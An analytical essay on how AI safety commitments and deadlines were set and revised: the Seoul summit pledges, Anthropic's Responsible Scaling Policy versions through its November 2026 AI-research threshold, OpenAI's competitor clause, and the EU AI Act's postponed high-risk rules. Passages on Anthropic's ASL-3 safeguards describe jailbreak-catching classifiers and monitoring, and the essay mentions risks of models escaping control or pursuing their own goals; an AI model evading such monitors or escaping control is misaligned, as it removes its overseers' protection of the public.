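At a summit in Seoul on May 21, 2024, sixteen AI companies each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, a deadline set by the diplomatic calendar. France was to host that summit in Paris in February 2025. Each framework had to state the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable and how the company would keep them below it. If a company couldn't keep the risks below that level, it would not develop or deploy the model. The companies also promised to test their models for severe risks, protect unreleased models from thieves and disloyal staff, and encourage outsiders to report flaws.

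Nothing about the models of 2024 made nine months the right amount of time to write a safety framework. The deadline only had to make it embarrassing for a company to arrive at the Paris summit without one. Nine months was long enough, since writing a framework is paperwork rather than research and a willing company can finish one in weeks.

The deadline worked for many of the companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the last days before the Paris summit or as it opened. Elon Musk's xAI produced a draft that covered only future models and promised a final version within three months, but took about six. Mistral AI, the best-known developer in the host country, and the Chinese company Zhipu had published no framework by the summit. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit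 2024* (2024) gained new signatories as late as February 7, 2025, three days before the summit began.

Most of the frameworks covered biological weapons and cyberattacks. The companies described how they would test for dangerous abilities, how they would protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run) and when they would stop. They defined their thresholds in words such as "significantly help", and each company decided for itself whether a model had reached them. Meeting the deadline therefore showed that a company had a framework, but not that the framework was good. In Seoul, 27 countries had also agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risk, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The Paris summit ended without any, so there was no common standard for judging the companies.

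Companies kept their promises about conduct less well than their promise to publish. At the first summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, four leading developers agreed to let the British government test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given that access. Missing access is harder for the public to notice than a missing document, and it took a journalist with sources to discover it.

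### Scores for the White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies made eight commitments to the White House, including to test models before release, protect model weights, share information about risks and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Nine more companies joined later. The commitments had no deadline and were to last until regulations covered much the same issues, so their expiry depended on legislation rather than technical progress. Neither these commitments nor the White House accord of September 2026 carried a legal penalty.

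Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen companies against a detailed rubric based on the eight promises. They gave credit only for behaviour the companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven scored zero.

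A zero on this scale means that the public had no evidence that those eleven companies had kept the promise. The companies may still have protected their models, since firms have good reasons not to describe their security measures. The study also couldn't find any company late, because the promise had no deadline.

### Anthropic's if-then promise

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, was tied to model capabilities rather than to a date, as the Seoul pledge was. Anthropic adopted it in September 2023. If a model reached a certain capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have a stricter set of safeguards in place, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards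 in place before reaching the next level. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic gave up little when it made the promise, because it didn't think any of its models were close to the dangerous levels. It had described levels 2 and 3 in detail and left level 4 and above mostly blank, hoping to fill them in later.

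The first version of the policy also required Anthropic to evaluate its models every three months. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic admitted that it had finished its latest round of evaluations three days late, and said the extra time had produced better tests. Some of its evaluations had also lacked basic techniques for getting a model to show its full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. In version 2.0, of October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had made teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones.

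A technical finding could easily have caused that change, since Anthropic had learned how long a careful evaluation takes. The same is true of another rule it relaxed, which required its tests to leave a sixfold safety margin between a model and a dangerous threshold. Anthropic found that nobody could yet predict models' abilities well enough to measure such a margin. Longer intervals are riskier when models improve quickly, so Anthropic kept a second trigger, which required a new evaluation whenever effective compute (a measure combining computing power with better training methods) had grown fourfold.

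Version 2.0 also reversed the burden of proof by requiring Anthropic to make the case that a model was far enough from a threshold. If the company could not rule out a danger, it had to use stronger safeguards.

### The safeguards of May 2025

That rule first applied in full on May 22, 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons.

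Anthropic had published a plan for these safeguards seven months earlier. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems trained to recognise dangerous material, would scan users' questions and the model's answers as it wrote them. Afterwards, a cheap model would flag suspicious conversations for a stronger model to examine. Staff would patch any new jailbreak (a trick that gets a model to ignore its restrictions), and trusted users such as safety testers could get exemptions. Anthropic also planned tighter security for its model weights.

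The decision to add safeguards has a good technical basis because it followed from test results and a rule Anthropic had written before seeing them. The date is harder to explain from outside because the safeguards and the model were released on the same day. Anthropic may have held the model until the safeguards were ready, or hurried the safeguards to meet a planned launch.

Anthropic had also made the standard easier to meet on March 31, seven weeks before the launch. It dropped its commitment to write the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. It said that dangerous abilities don't come in neat steps, so the rule added needless complexity. That may well be true, but the rule would have required Anthropic to define the tests for level 4 before it released a model that needed level 3.

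Then, on May 14, eight days before the launch, Anthropic narrowed the list of thieves that its security had to stop. The earlier version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which logs past changes, the company reasoned that the danger from biological weapons came mainly from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It considered a jailbreak that worked on every question more likely than theft to lead to such use, and it thought few employees would be capable of the theft anyway.

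This argument about how attacks work is plausible, but one employee who leaked the weights online could also give large numbers of people an unguarded model, and no patch could undo the leak. The argument would have been just as valid in October 2024, when Anthropic wrote the stricter version. Perhaps nobody studied the insider rule closely until the company had to certify that it met the standard, or perhaps the security team found that it couldn't meet the rule in time. Anthropic cited no new finding about insiders, so the approaching launch explains the timing of the change better than a technical discovery does.

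### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0, which removed the unconditional promise to pause. Its stated reasons concerned its tests, its competitors and governments.

The tests had failed to show clearly when a model crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic (2026) wrote that capability levels set in advance had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials could give better evidence, but more powerful models were available by the time a trial ended, as happened with the trial of novices in Massachusetts.

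Outsiders can partly confirm this account, and it could justify several of the changes. In version 3.0, Anthropic stopped listing specific controls for future models and said that developers should instead make a strong argument that the risk is contained. A company might reasonably do that after finding the limits of its checklists. However, uncertain test results do not justify dropping the promise to pause. If a company can't tell whether it has crossed a dangerous line, the cautious response is to act early, as Anthropic did in May 2025. Anthropic's reason for linking uncertain results to the pause was political. It said they gave it a "weak external case" for persuading other companies and governments to act as well.

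The main reason the policy itself gives for dropping the promise is competition. In 2023, Anthropic had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low, whatever other developers did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that society should care about the total risk from all developers. It says that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the company that stopped could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic therefore listed the safeguards it thought the whole industry needed, but wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It admitted that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so this reason rested on a forecast of what rivals would do.

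Anthropic's most openly political complaint was about governments. It had hoped that reaching a capability threshold would prompt governments to impose the same rules on everyone. Instead it found "an anti-regulatory political climate" and little progress on safety in Washington. It counted the transparency laws in California and New York and the European code of practice among the policy's successes, but none of them would make Anthropic's rivals pause too.

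Another argument was both technical and political. RAND, an American research organisation, ranks the security of model weights on a five-level scale. Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that level 5, which is designed to stop the best state hackers when they make a target their top priority, is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. That is a technical reason for a company not to promise level 5 on its own. But in the same version of the policy, Anthropic suggested that the industry would need roughly level 4 for its most dangerous models. RAND's judgement about level 5 doesn't show that one company can't reach level 4, and Anthropic gave no estimate of how long that would take.

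### What remained of the promise

Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay, which depends on its competitors. It applies to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could do the work of large, first-rate research teams or dramatically speed it up.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
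| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To match or exceed their safeguards, and to delay until it does |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |
| A competitor is close behind and its safeguards are weak or unknown | No promise to delay |

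The last row is not in the policy. It covers the case the other three rows leave out, which closely resembles the race that Anthropic gave as its reason for the rewrite.

When Anthropic is ahead, the new wording limits how far it can fall behind by delaying. Under the 2023 promise, it might have had to wait for years while competitors overtook it. Under version 3.0, it can stop waiting once it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. Version 3.0 sets no such limit on a delay to match safer competitors, but it requires that delay only if there is strong evidence that all of them have contained the risk. Both of the new promises depend on evidence about rivals' unreleased models, which rivals have strong reasons to hide.

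In return, Anthropic promised more disclosure. It must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outside experts must review any report that covers highly capable models and leaves out important information. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by pointing to risks that other developers create anyway, the report needs approval from both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who help choose the board. The reports are due at fixed intervals because it is fairly easy to predict how long one takes to write.

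Anthropic also began publishing safety goals with target dates, which it doesn't treat as binding. One goal was to build an automated system that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic set a target of January 1, 2027, and wrote that it had "moderate confidence" and a technical path in mind, though research was hard to predict. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached the goal on October 6, 2026. It had compared the system with bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September.

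This is one of the few dates in Anthropic's policy that engineers plausibly set by estimating the work, and they finished almost three months early. Anthropic also chose the goal, ran the comparison and graded the result. Missing the date would have caused some embarrassment but wouldn't have delayed any model.

### OpenAI's clause about competitors

Ten months earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI had said in its framework that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

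The use of this clause can depend partly on a technical finding. Testers can measure what a rival's model can do, and if it already gives anyone detailed help with a weapon, a filter on OpenAI's model prevents less harm than before. But the finding shows only that the filter is less useful. The filter still works as well as it did and costs the same to run, so the reason for removing it would be commercial, in that customers might prefer a product without it.

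OpenAI's clause allows it to weaken existing safeguards, but only after a competitor releases a dangerous system. Under version 3.0, Anthropic's promise to delay when it is ahead lapses as soon as the company stops believing it has a significant lead, even if no rival has released anything dangerous. However, Anthropic said it would maintain or improve the safeguards it introduced in May 2025.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, defended the rewrite in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that the policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise its main commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have got the impression that the company was, like Ulysses, "binding ourselves to the mast". His point weakens the accusation that Anthropic broke its word, but it also makes the original promise weaker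 evidence of sincerity, because a promise the company could revise did less to tie its hands, in Fearon's terms.

### Whether the promise became too expensive

Critics think Anthropic dropped the promise because it was about to matter. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode included version 3.0 in a list of complaints about the company, saying it abandoned "unilateral commitments to slow or stop". The list, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, also includes enormous purchases of computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. With investments on this scale, Anthropic had far more to lose from a pause than it did in 2023.

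The dates give this view some support. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said that its newest model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Anthropic was open about how close the higher levels were and said it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching them. The timing could reflect either honest planning or an attempt to escape the commitment.

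Crossing the threshold Anthropic was struggling with in February would have required it to write a detailed case about the danger of its models pursuing their own goals, but not to pause for long. Anthropic had already decided to publish such reports as a precaution. The burdensome requirements applied at higher levels, which Anthropic had never fully defined, so nobody can say how long a pause the old promise would have required, or whether it would have required one at all in 2026.

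Amodei answered Calvin with a list of his own, which included Anthropic's strict filters on biology, its support for California's safety law and for export controls, its refusal to sell to companies based in China, and its delay of the Mythos model. Mowshowitz agreed that these decisions had cost Anthropic a great deal, though he thought other considerations had left it little choice in several of them. The list is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up money for safety, but weaker evidence that it would pause, because a company can willingly pay for filters and still find a pause too expensive.

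Anthropic's argument that a lone pause would not reduce the total risk deserves a separate test, since it could be right whatever the company's motives were. If each developer's chance of causing a catastrophe is independent of the others', the total risk from three developers is:

total risk = 1 − (1 − risk from A) × (1 − risk from B) × (1 − risk from C)

As an invented example, suppose company A is careful and has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe over some period, while companies B and C each have a 3 per cent chance. The combined chance of a catastrophe is about 6.9 per cent. If A stops and nothing else changes, it falls to 5.9 per cent. But A's customers and researchers may move to B and C, which then grow faster and take more risks. If that raises the risk from each to 3.5 per cent, the combined chance returns to about 6.9 per cent and the pause has not reduced the risk.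 Any larger increase would make the pause harmful.

The dispute therefore depends on how much of A's business and talent would move and how much danger that would add. Anthropic gave no estimate of either. The answer probably also depends on the type of danger. Someone who wants help with a weapon will look for the least guarded model, so withholding one well-guarded model may change little. But each developer adds its own risk that a model will escape its control, and a company that stops training more capable models avoids adding to that risk.

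A pause might also influence people outside the company. In 2023, Anthropic hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade others to act, but by 2026 it had concluded that this mostly hadn't worked. However, it had only announced that it couldn't rule out a danger. It had never stopped training and told governments why, so the effect of doing so is unknown. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that developers can build it safely, but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

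### Later versions and the threshold of November 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In April, it clarified in version 3.1 that it could still pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate, and added that it "would strongly consider" one even where the policy didn't require it. This reassured some readers but created no new obligation. Later that month, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers, a change that, like the one in version 3.1, didn't need a technical finding.

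The revisions to the thresholds are different. In May, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Instead of significantly helping a team of experts, a model must now be able to replace a specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit, one of perhaps a few hundred in the world. The new test is harder to meet, but it also describes more exactly what prevents such attacks, so biologists could have suggested it on technical grounds. At the same time, Anthropic lowered the scale of harm it had in mind from far worse than Covid-19 to comparable or worse.

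The threshold for automated AI research proved the hardest to define. In February, Anthropic had described it as a model that could compress two years of progress into one. By July, in version 3.4, there were two ways to reach it. Either Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or Anthropic had to observe or expect a doubling in the speed of AI progress, with automation as a plausible main cause. Doubling the speed means fitting two years of growth into one, so the yearly growth is squared:

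growth in a year at double speed = (normal yearly growth)²

In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of training methods each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold increase. At double speed, the yearly increase would be 81-fold. Anthropic added that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but other obstacles kept the overall pace steady, because such a trend would not necessarily be self-reinforcing.

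By November, evaluators were arguing about a figure very close to the threshold, a twofold acceleration. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and had access to the full report, calculated 1.97 from the company's own figures. With the baseline from Anthropic's example, a factor of 1.97 means growth of about 76-fold a year, compared with 81-fold at a factor of two. No existing measurement of AI progress is precise enough to tell those apart. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, though most of the relevant researchers in both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. This dispute supports Anthropic's complaint about ambiguous thresholds better than anything the company cited in February.

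On November 10, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold. It based the decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what its current models had done. Allowing this makes technical sense because most measures of progress lag behind the research, and a company that waits for them may act too late. But outsiders can't check the decision, since Anthropic hasn't published the forecasts behind it, named the models it has in mind, or said when it expects them.

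The disclosure was very different from the alarm that Anthropic had imagined in 2023. It appeared in an amendment to the prospectus for the company's share sale, and Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. American law requires a company to disclose important risks when it sells shares, so the listing probably determined when the public found out.

Under the policy at the time, meeting the threshold did not stop Anthropic from training or releasing anything. It called for steps the company had already planned, including ambitious security research, detailed records of all its important AI development, systematic checks on how its models behave, and reports that outsiders review. Anthropic could have a duty to delay only if it also had clear evidence that no competitor was close, or strong evidence that every competitor with such a model had contained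 the risk and that Anthropic had not yet matched them. In the filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications". On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* quotes him as saying that it had done so "proactively".

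## The European Union's postponement of its high-risk rules

Anthropic could revise its safety framework on its own, but the European Union must pass a new law to change a date in an existing one. Its AI Act came into force on August 1, 2024, and the duties it imposes were to start in stages until August 2027. In July 2026, the Union postponed the most detailed of them, the rules for high-risk AI systems. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, had proposed the change eight months earlier. The elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, then amended and passed it.

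The Commission argued that companies couldn't reasonably follow the rules before the technical standards that explain them were ready. Critics saw the postponement as a concession to industry and to the American government. The standards were late, which is a good reason for some delay but doesn't fully explain the dates the Union chose.

### What the rules require

The AI Act classifies systems as "high-risk" based on their use, not their capability. One group consists of systems with sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications, marking exams, deciding who can get a loan, and helping police or border officials. The other consists of AI that performs a safety function in products the EU already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts.

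A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, would have to identify and reduce the risks, check its training data for errors and bias, and document how the system works. The software would have to keep records of its operation, let a person oversee it, and be accurate and secure enough for its purpose. The company would also need a quality management system (internal procedures for keeping the product up to standard) and a plan for spotting problems after the sale. Before selling the software, the company would have to carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the product meets the rules. Companies can do this check themselves for most sensitive uses, but many regulated products need an outside assessor approved by a national authority.

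The act states these duties in general terms. It requires an appropriate level of accuracy, for instance, without giving a figure. At the Commission's request, European standards bodies write harmonised standards, which are meant to turn the legal duties into detailed procedures and tests. A company that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators must treat its product as meeting the matching legal requirements unless they have evidence that it doesn't.

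Companies don't have to use the standards, but without them they must work out their own method and hope that the regulator accepts it. In 2021, the Commission estimated that complying would cost a company that follows normal business procedures at most about €10,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases. It later surveyed members of its AI Pact, a voluntary scheme for companies preparing for the act. A fifth of respondents expected their costs to be at least 80 per cent higher without standards or similar help. An 80 per cent increase on the 2021 estimate would be about €8,000, which is trivial for an aircraft manufacturer but not for a start-up. Both figures are uncertain, because the companies had an interest in giving high numbers and the 2021 estimate predates the act's final text.

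### The old and new dates

The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The table compares its dates with the original ones and with those the European Commission proposed on November 19, 2025, in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025).

| Duties | Original start | Commission's proposal | Final law | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
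| Sensitive uses, such as hiring | August 2, 2026 | 6 months after support for companies is ready, December 2, 2027 at the latest | December 2, 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | 12 months after support is ready, August 2, 2028 at the latest | August 2, 2028 | 12 months |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2, 2026 | February 2, 2027 | December 2, 2026 | 4 months |
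| General-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | No change | No change | None |

For some products, the delay will last much longer than sixteen months. The high-risk rules don't apply to a system that was on the market before they start, unless its maker later changes the design significantly. One unit sold before then exempts every later unit of the same type and model. A company that launches its hiring software in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it without meeting the new duties, as long as the design stays much the same. Under the old timetable, it would have had to comply from the first sale. Software makers revise their products often, so many will lose the exemption fairly soon. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.

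### Why the standards were late

The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, before legislators had agreed on the text of the act, and wanted them by April 2025. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, the two main European standards organisations, took on the work. It planned five basic standards, on trustworthiness, risk management, quality management, cybersecurity and conformity assessment, and more specialised ones on subjects such as bias. The final text of the act was published in July 2024, which left the committee about nine months to match its drafts to the law.

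In September 2025, the committee presented its progress to national officials in *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025). It expected to deliver the first standards in the third or fourth quarter of 2026, 15 to 20 months late. It explained that the standards were complex and the first of their kind, and that people from more than 20 countries had to agree on them. Many of the experts who joined had never drafted a standard. Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, also blamed the standards bodies' limited resources and a timetable that was tight from the start.

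On that forecast, the first standards would have appeared at about the same time as the duties they explained, or up to five months later, so companies would have had no time to apply them. The presumption of conformity would have taken longer still because, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission first has to review each standard and list it in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws.

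It's less clear how badly the committee missed its revised deadline. The committee's presentation gives that deadline as August 2026, but the Commission wrote in November 2025 that the standards bodies had failed to meet a deadline of August 31, 2025. Both dates are later than the original, and the committee's forecast would have been a problem for companies under either.

Many national governments also missed their August 2, 2025 deadline to name the authorities that would enforce the act. Without those authorities, outside assessors couldn't get the approval they needed to check products. A company whose product required such a check might have been unable to sell it, however well the company had prepared.

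The unfinished standards and the unready authorities both justify a delay, but only the standards are a technical reason for one. Much of the time spent on the standards went on reaching agreement rather than on engineering. Appointing a regulator is an administrative decision that a government can speed up. In the Council, governments that had missed their own deadline voted to give companies more time, partly because the authorities weren't ready.

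### The pressure for a delay

On July 3, 2025, the leaders of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, published an open letter asking the Commission to "stop the clock" for two years on the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules were making it harder for European companies to compete. The heads of Siemens and SAP wanted the EU to rewrite the rules more thoroughly. On July 4, a Commission spokesman replied to the letter that there would be no pause and no grace period.

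Some governments also wanted more time. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause in June. In September, Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, said the EU should pause the high-risk stage until it better understood the drawbacks. His 2024 report had made competitiveness a priority in Brussels. On November 18, at a summit in Berlin, France and Germany called for a twelve-month delay. The Commission published its proposal the following day.

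The American government had objected to European technology rules all year. Vice President JD Vance criticised excessive regulation of AI at the Paris summit in February, and in August President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies. These objections gave the Commission a reason to look flexible, but they don't show that American pressure caused this delay.

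Supporters of the postponement had a reasonable case. If the duties had started without standards or regulators, large companies could have paid lawyers to interpret the act, while small ones might have kept products off the market. Regulators in different countries could also have interpreted the same duty differently. In a 2025 Commission consultation, companies developing AI most often named the lack of standards and guidance as the main obstacle. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a law firm's analysis, pointed out that the proposal kept the main duties for high-risk systems and mostly changed the timing.

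Opponents replied that systems nobody had properly checked would keep rejecting people for jobs and loans. In November 2025, more than a hundred civil society groups and trade unions urged the Commission not to weaken its digital laws. Critics could also point out that the standards were optional and that companies had known the start date since 2024. A late change penalises the companies that prepared on time, as Judge Leventhal worried it would penalise Ford in the car-emissions case.

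In June 2025, before the companies' letter, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said she wouldn't rule out postponing parts of the act if the standards weren't ready in time. This supports the technical explanation, because she named the condition in advance and the committee later reported that it would miss the date. But between the Commission's refusal in July and its proposal in November, both the evidence that the standards would be late and the political pressure grew, so the timing alone can't show which changed the Commission's mind.

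Late standards don't explain the aims of the rest of the package. The European Commission began its proposal by promising to strengthen European competitiveness and reduce the burden of regulation. The final law also permanently removed machinery from the products directly subject to the high-risk duties. Instead, the Commission must write similar requirements into the EU's machinery rules, to apply by August 2, 2028. Parliament and the Council justified this change by the overlap between the two sets of rules, which may be a good reason but doesn't depend on whether the standards were late.

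### Where the sixteen months came from

The Commission didn't publish a calculation for either of its latest dates. It described its amendments as "technical in nature" and said there were no policy options worth comparing in an impact assessment, the study of costs and benefits that usually accompanies a major proposal. Yet it could have compared the twelve-month delay that France and Germany had suggested with the twenty-four months that the companies had asked for.

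A rough calculation gives a date near the one the Commission chose. The Commission thought companies making systems for sensitive uses needed six months to prepare once the necessary support was available. For the rules to apply on December 2, 2027, that support would have to be ready by June 2, 2027. This is five to eleven months after the committee expected to finish its first standards, which leaves time for the later ones and for the Commission's reviews. A twelve-month delay would have required everything to be ready by February 2027, which looks tight, and a twenty-four-month delay by February 2028, which looks generous. Sixteen months is therefore a plausible technical estimate, but fourteen or eighteen would have been about as easy to defend. Sixteen months also falls between what the two governments and the companies wanted, as a compromise would, although there is no public record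 of one.

The Commission's explanation for treating the two groups differently is weaker. It said the gap between the new dates was consistent with the gap between the old ones, and Parliament and the Council repeated this in the final law. But the gap shrank from twelve months to eight.

The official reasons for a delay do little to determine its length, as the rule on marking AI-generated content shows. The Commission proposed six extra months for systems already on sale, so that companies could "adapt their practices within a reasonable time without disrupting the market". Parliament and the Council cut this to four months but justified it in the same words.

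### From a condition to fixed dates

The Commission had wanted the high-risk duties to start once companies had the help they needed. It would formally confirm that this help was available, and the duties would follow after six months for sensitive uses or twelve months for products. If the confirmation came too late or never came, they would start on the latest dates anyway. For sensitive uses, the rule was:

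start date = the earlier of (confirmation date + 6 months) and December 2, 2027

Parliament and the Council removed the condition and turned the latest dates into fixed start dates. The confirmation dates in this table are invented.

| Commission confirms that support is ready | Start under the proposal | Start under the final law |
|---|---|---|
| December 1, 2026 | June 1, 2027 | December 2, 2027 |
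| March 1, 2027 | September 1, 2027 | December 2, 2027 |
| After June 2, 2027, or never | December 2, 2027 | December 2, 2027 |

The legislators gave up the chance of an earlier start in return for a date that companies could plan around. A spokesperson for the Parliament told Out-Law, a legal news service, that they hoped fixed dates would make the rules clearer and more predictable. Critics had complained about the proposal's movable start date. CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* warned that businesses would have "no firm date" and that the Commission could move the deadline based on its own view of whether everyone was ready. That was partly an overstatement, because the proposal set a latest date, but a company could have had only six months' notice that its duties would start earlier.

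The condition also gave the Commission discretion over when the duties would start. The support it had to confirm "may include" harmonised standards, other technical specifications or the Commission's own guidelines. The Commission could therefore have issued guidelines, declared them sufficient and started the duties before any standards were finished, or it could have waited for every document. Parliament and the Council removed that discretion when they removed the condition.

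Fixed dates also improve the incentives of the people writing the standards, many of whom work for companies that will have to follow the rules. Under the Commission's proposal, finishing early could have brought the duties forward, so a company that disliked those duties had a reason to let the discussions drag on. With a fixed date, slow work only leaves the company's engineers less time to prepare. There is no evidence that anyone was stalling.

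The change weakens the claim that the standards determined the final date. The duties will start in December 2027 whether the standards are ready by the end of 2026 or two years late. Parliament and the Council kept the latest dates the Commission had been willing to accept, but made them fixed start dates because they wanted certainty. The lateness of the standards explains why the Union acted and roughly explains why the Commission chose those dates as its limit.

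EU lawmakers also nearly missed their own deadline. If the amending law hadn't been in force by August 2, 2026, the original duties for high-risk uses would have started that day. The Council gave its final approval on June 29, and the law appeared in the Official Journal on July 24. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* called the timing "the very last minute". The law came into force on July 27, six days before the old start date. Careful companies had to keep preparing for August in case the postponement failed.

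### The general-purpose model rules that kept their date

The act also covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Their developers must document how the models work and publish a summary of the training data, and developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce severe risks. The Commission organised a voluntary code of practice to show companies how to comply. The act required the code to be ready by May 2, 2025, but it came out on July 10, only 23 days before the duties began. The companies that asked for a pause wanted it to cover these duties too, but the Commission kept the start date. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, another law firm's summary, confirms that the omnibus didn't suspend or defer the duties either.

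Late guidance therefore didn't always lead to a delay. The code was finished before the general-purpose duties began, while the first high-risk standards might have arrived months after the high-risk duties took effect. The general-purpose rules also directly affected far fewer companies, most of which had large legal departments. The Commission couldn't fine these developers until August 2026, so they had a year to adjust even though the official start date didn't move.

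The EU also had almost no chance of postponing the general-purpose duties by the time the companies sent their letter. The letter arrived only a month before the duties began, and the omnibus took about eight months to pass. If the companies had written a year earlier, the EU might have postponed the duties.

American officials had objected to the code of practice, which mainly affected American developers, but the general-purpose duties remained in place. European manufacturers cared more about the high-risk rules, which were postponed. This is some evidence that pressure from European industry mattered more than pressure from Washington, but it also fits the technical explanation, because the high-risk standards were much further behind.

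### Whether the standards are now on course

In October 2025, the standards bodies adopted a faster procedure. Normally, national members comment on a draft in a public enquiry and then vote formally on the revised text. Under the new procedure, a draft that does well in the enquiry can skip the formal vote. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), comments on such a draft would have to wait for the next version of the standard. The organisations called the measure "exceptional and temporary".

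They also set up a smaller group to finish the most delayed drafts. The law firm CMS reported that several members of the technical committee thought the changes could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. A company might design its procedures around the first version of a standard, then have to change them when the second version addresses the objections. Even so, an imperfect standard is probably more useful to most companies than none.

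The first important result, a standard on quality management systems, came in July 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* lists July 12 as the date of adoption and October 14 as the date the standard took effect. Adoption came more than fourteen months later than the Commission had first asked, but within the period the committee had forecast in September 2025. Adoption alone doesn't create a presumption of conformity, which still depends on the Commission's review and a listing in the Official Journal.

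One of the five basic standards is a start, but it doesn't show that the rest will be on time. The committee's forecast covered only its first standards, so meeting it is little evidence of how quickly the others will follow. Under the Commission's own preparation periods, the remaining standards for sensitive uses must be adopted, reviewed and listed by June 2, 2027, to give companies six months to prepare for December 2027. The corresponding date for products is August 2, 2027.

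Parliament and the Council gave the Commission until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance on how companies should monitor their products after sale. That is three months before the duties for sensitive uses begin, half the time the Commission had said companies needed to prepare. The Commission's guidelines on combining the AI Act with existing product rules are due by August 1, 2027, a year before the product duties start, which fits its estimate of preparation time.

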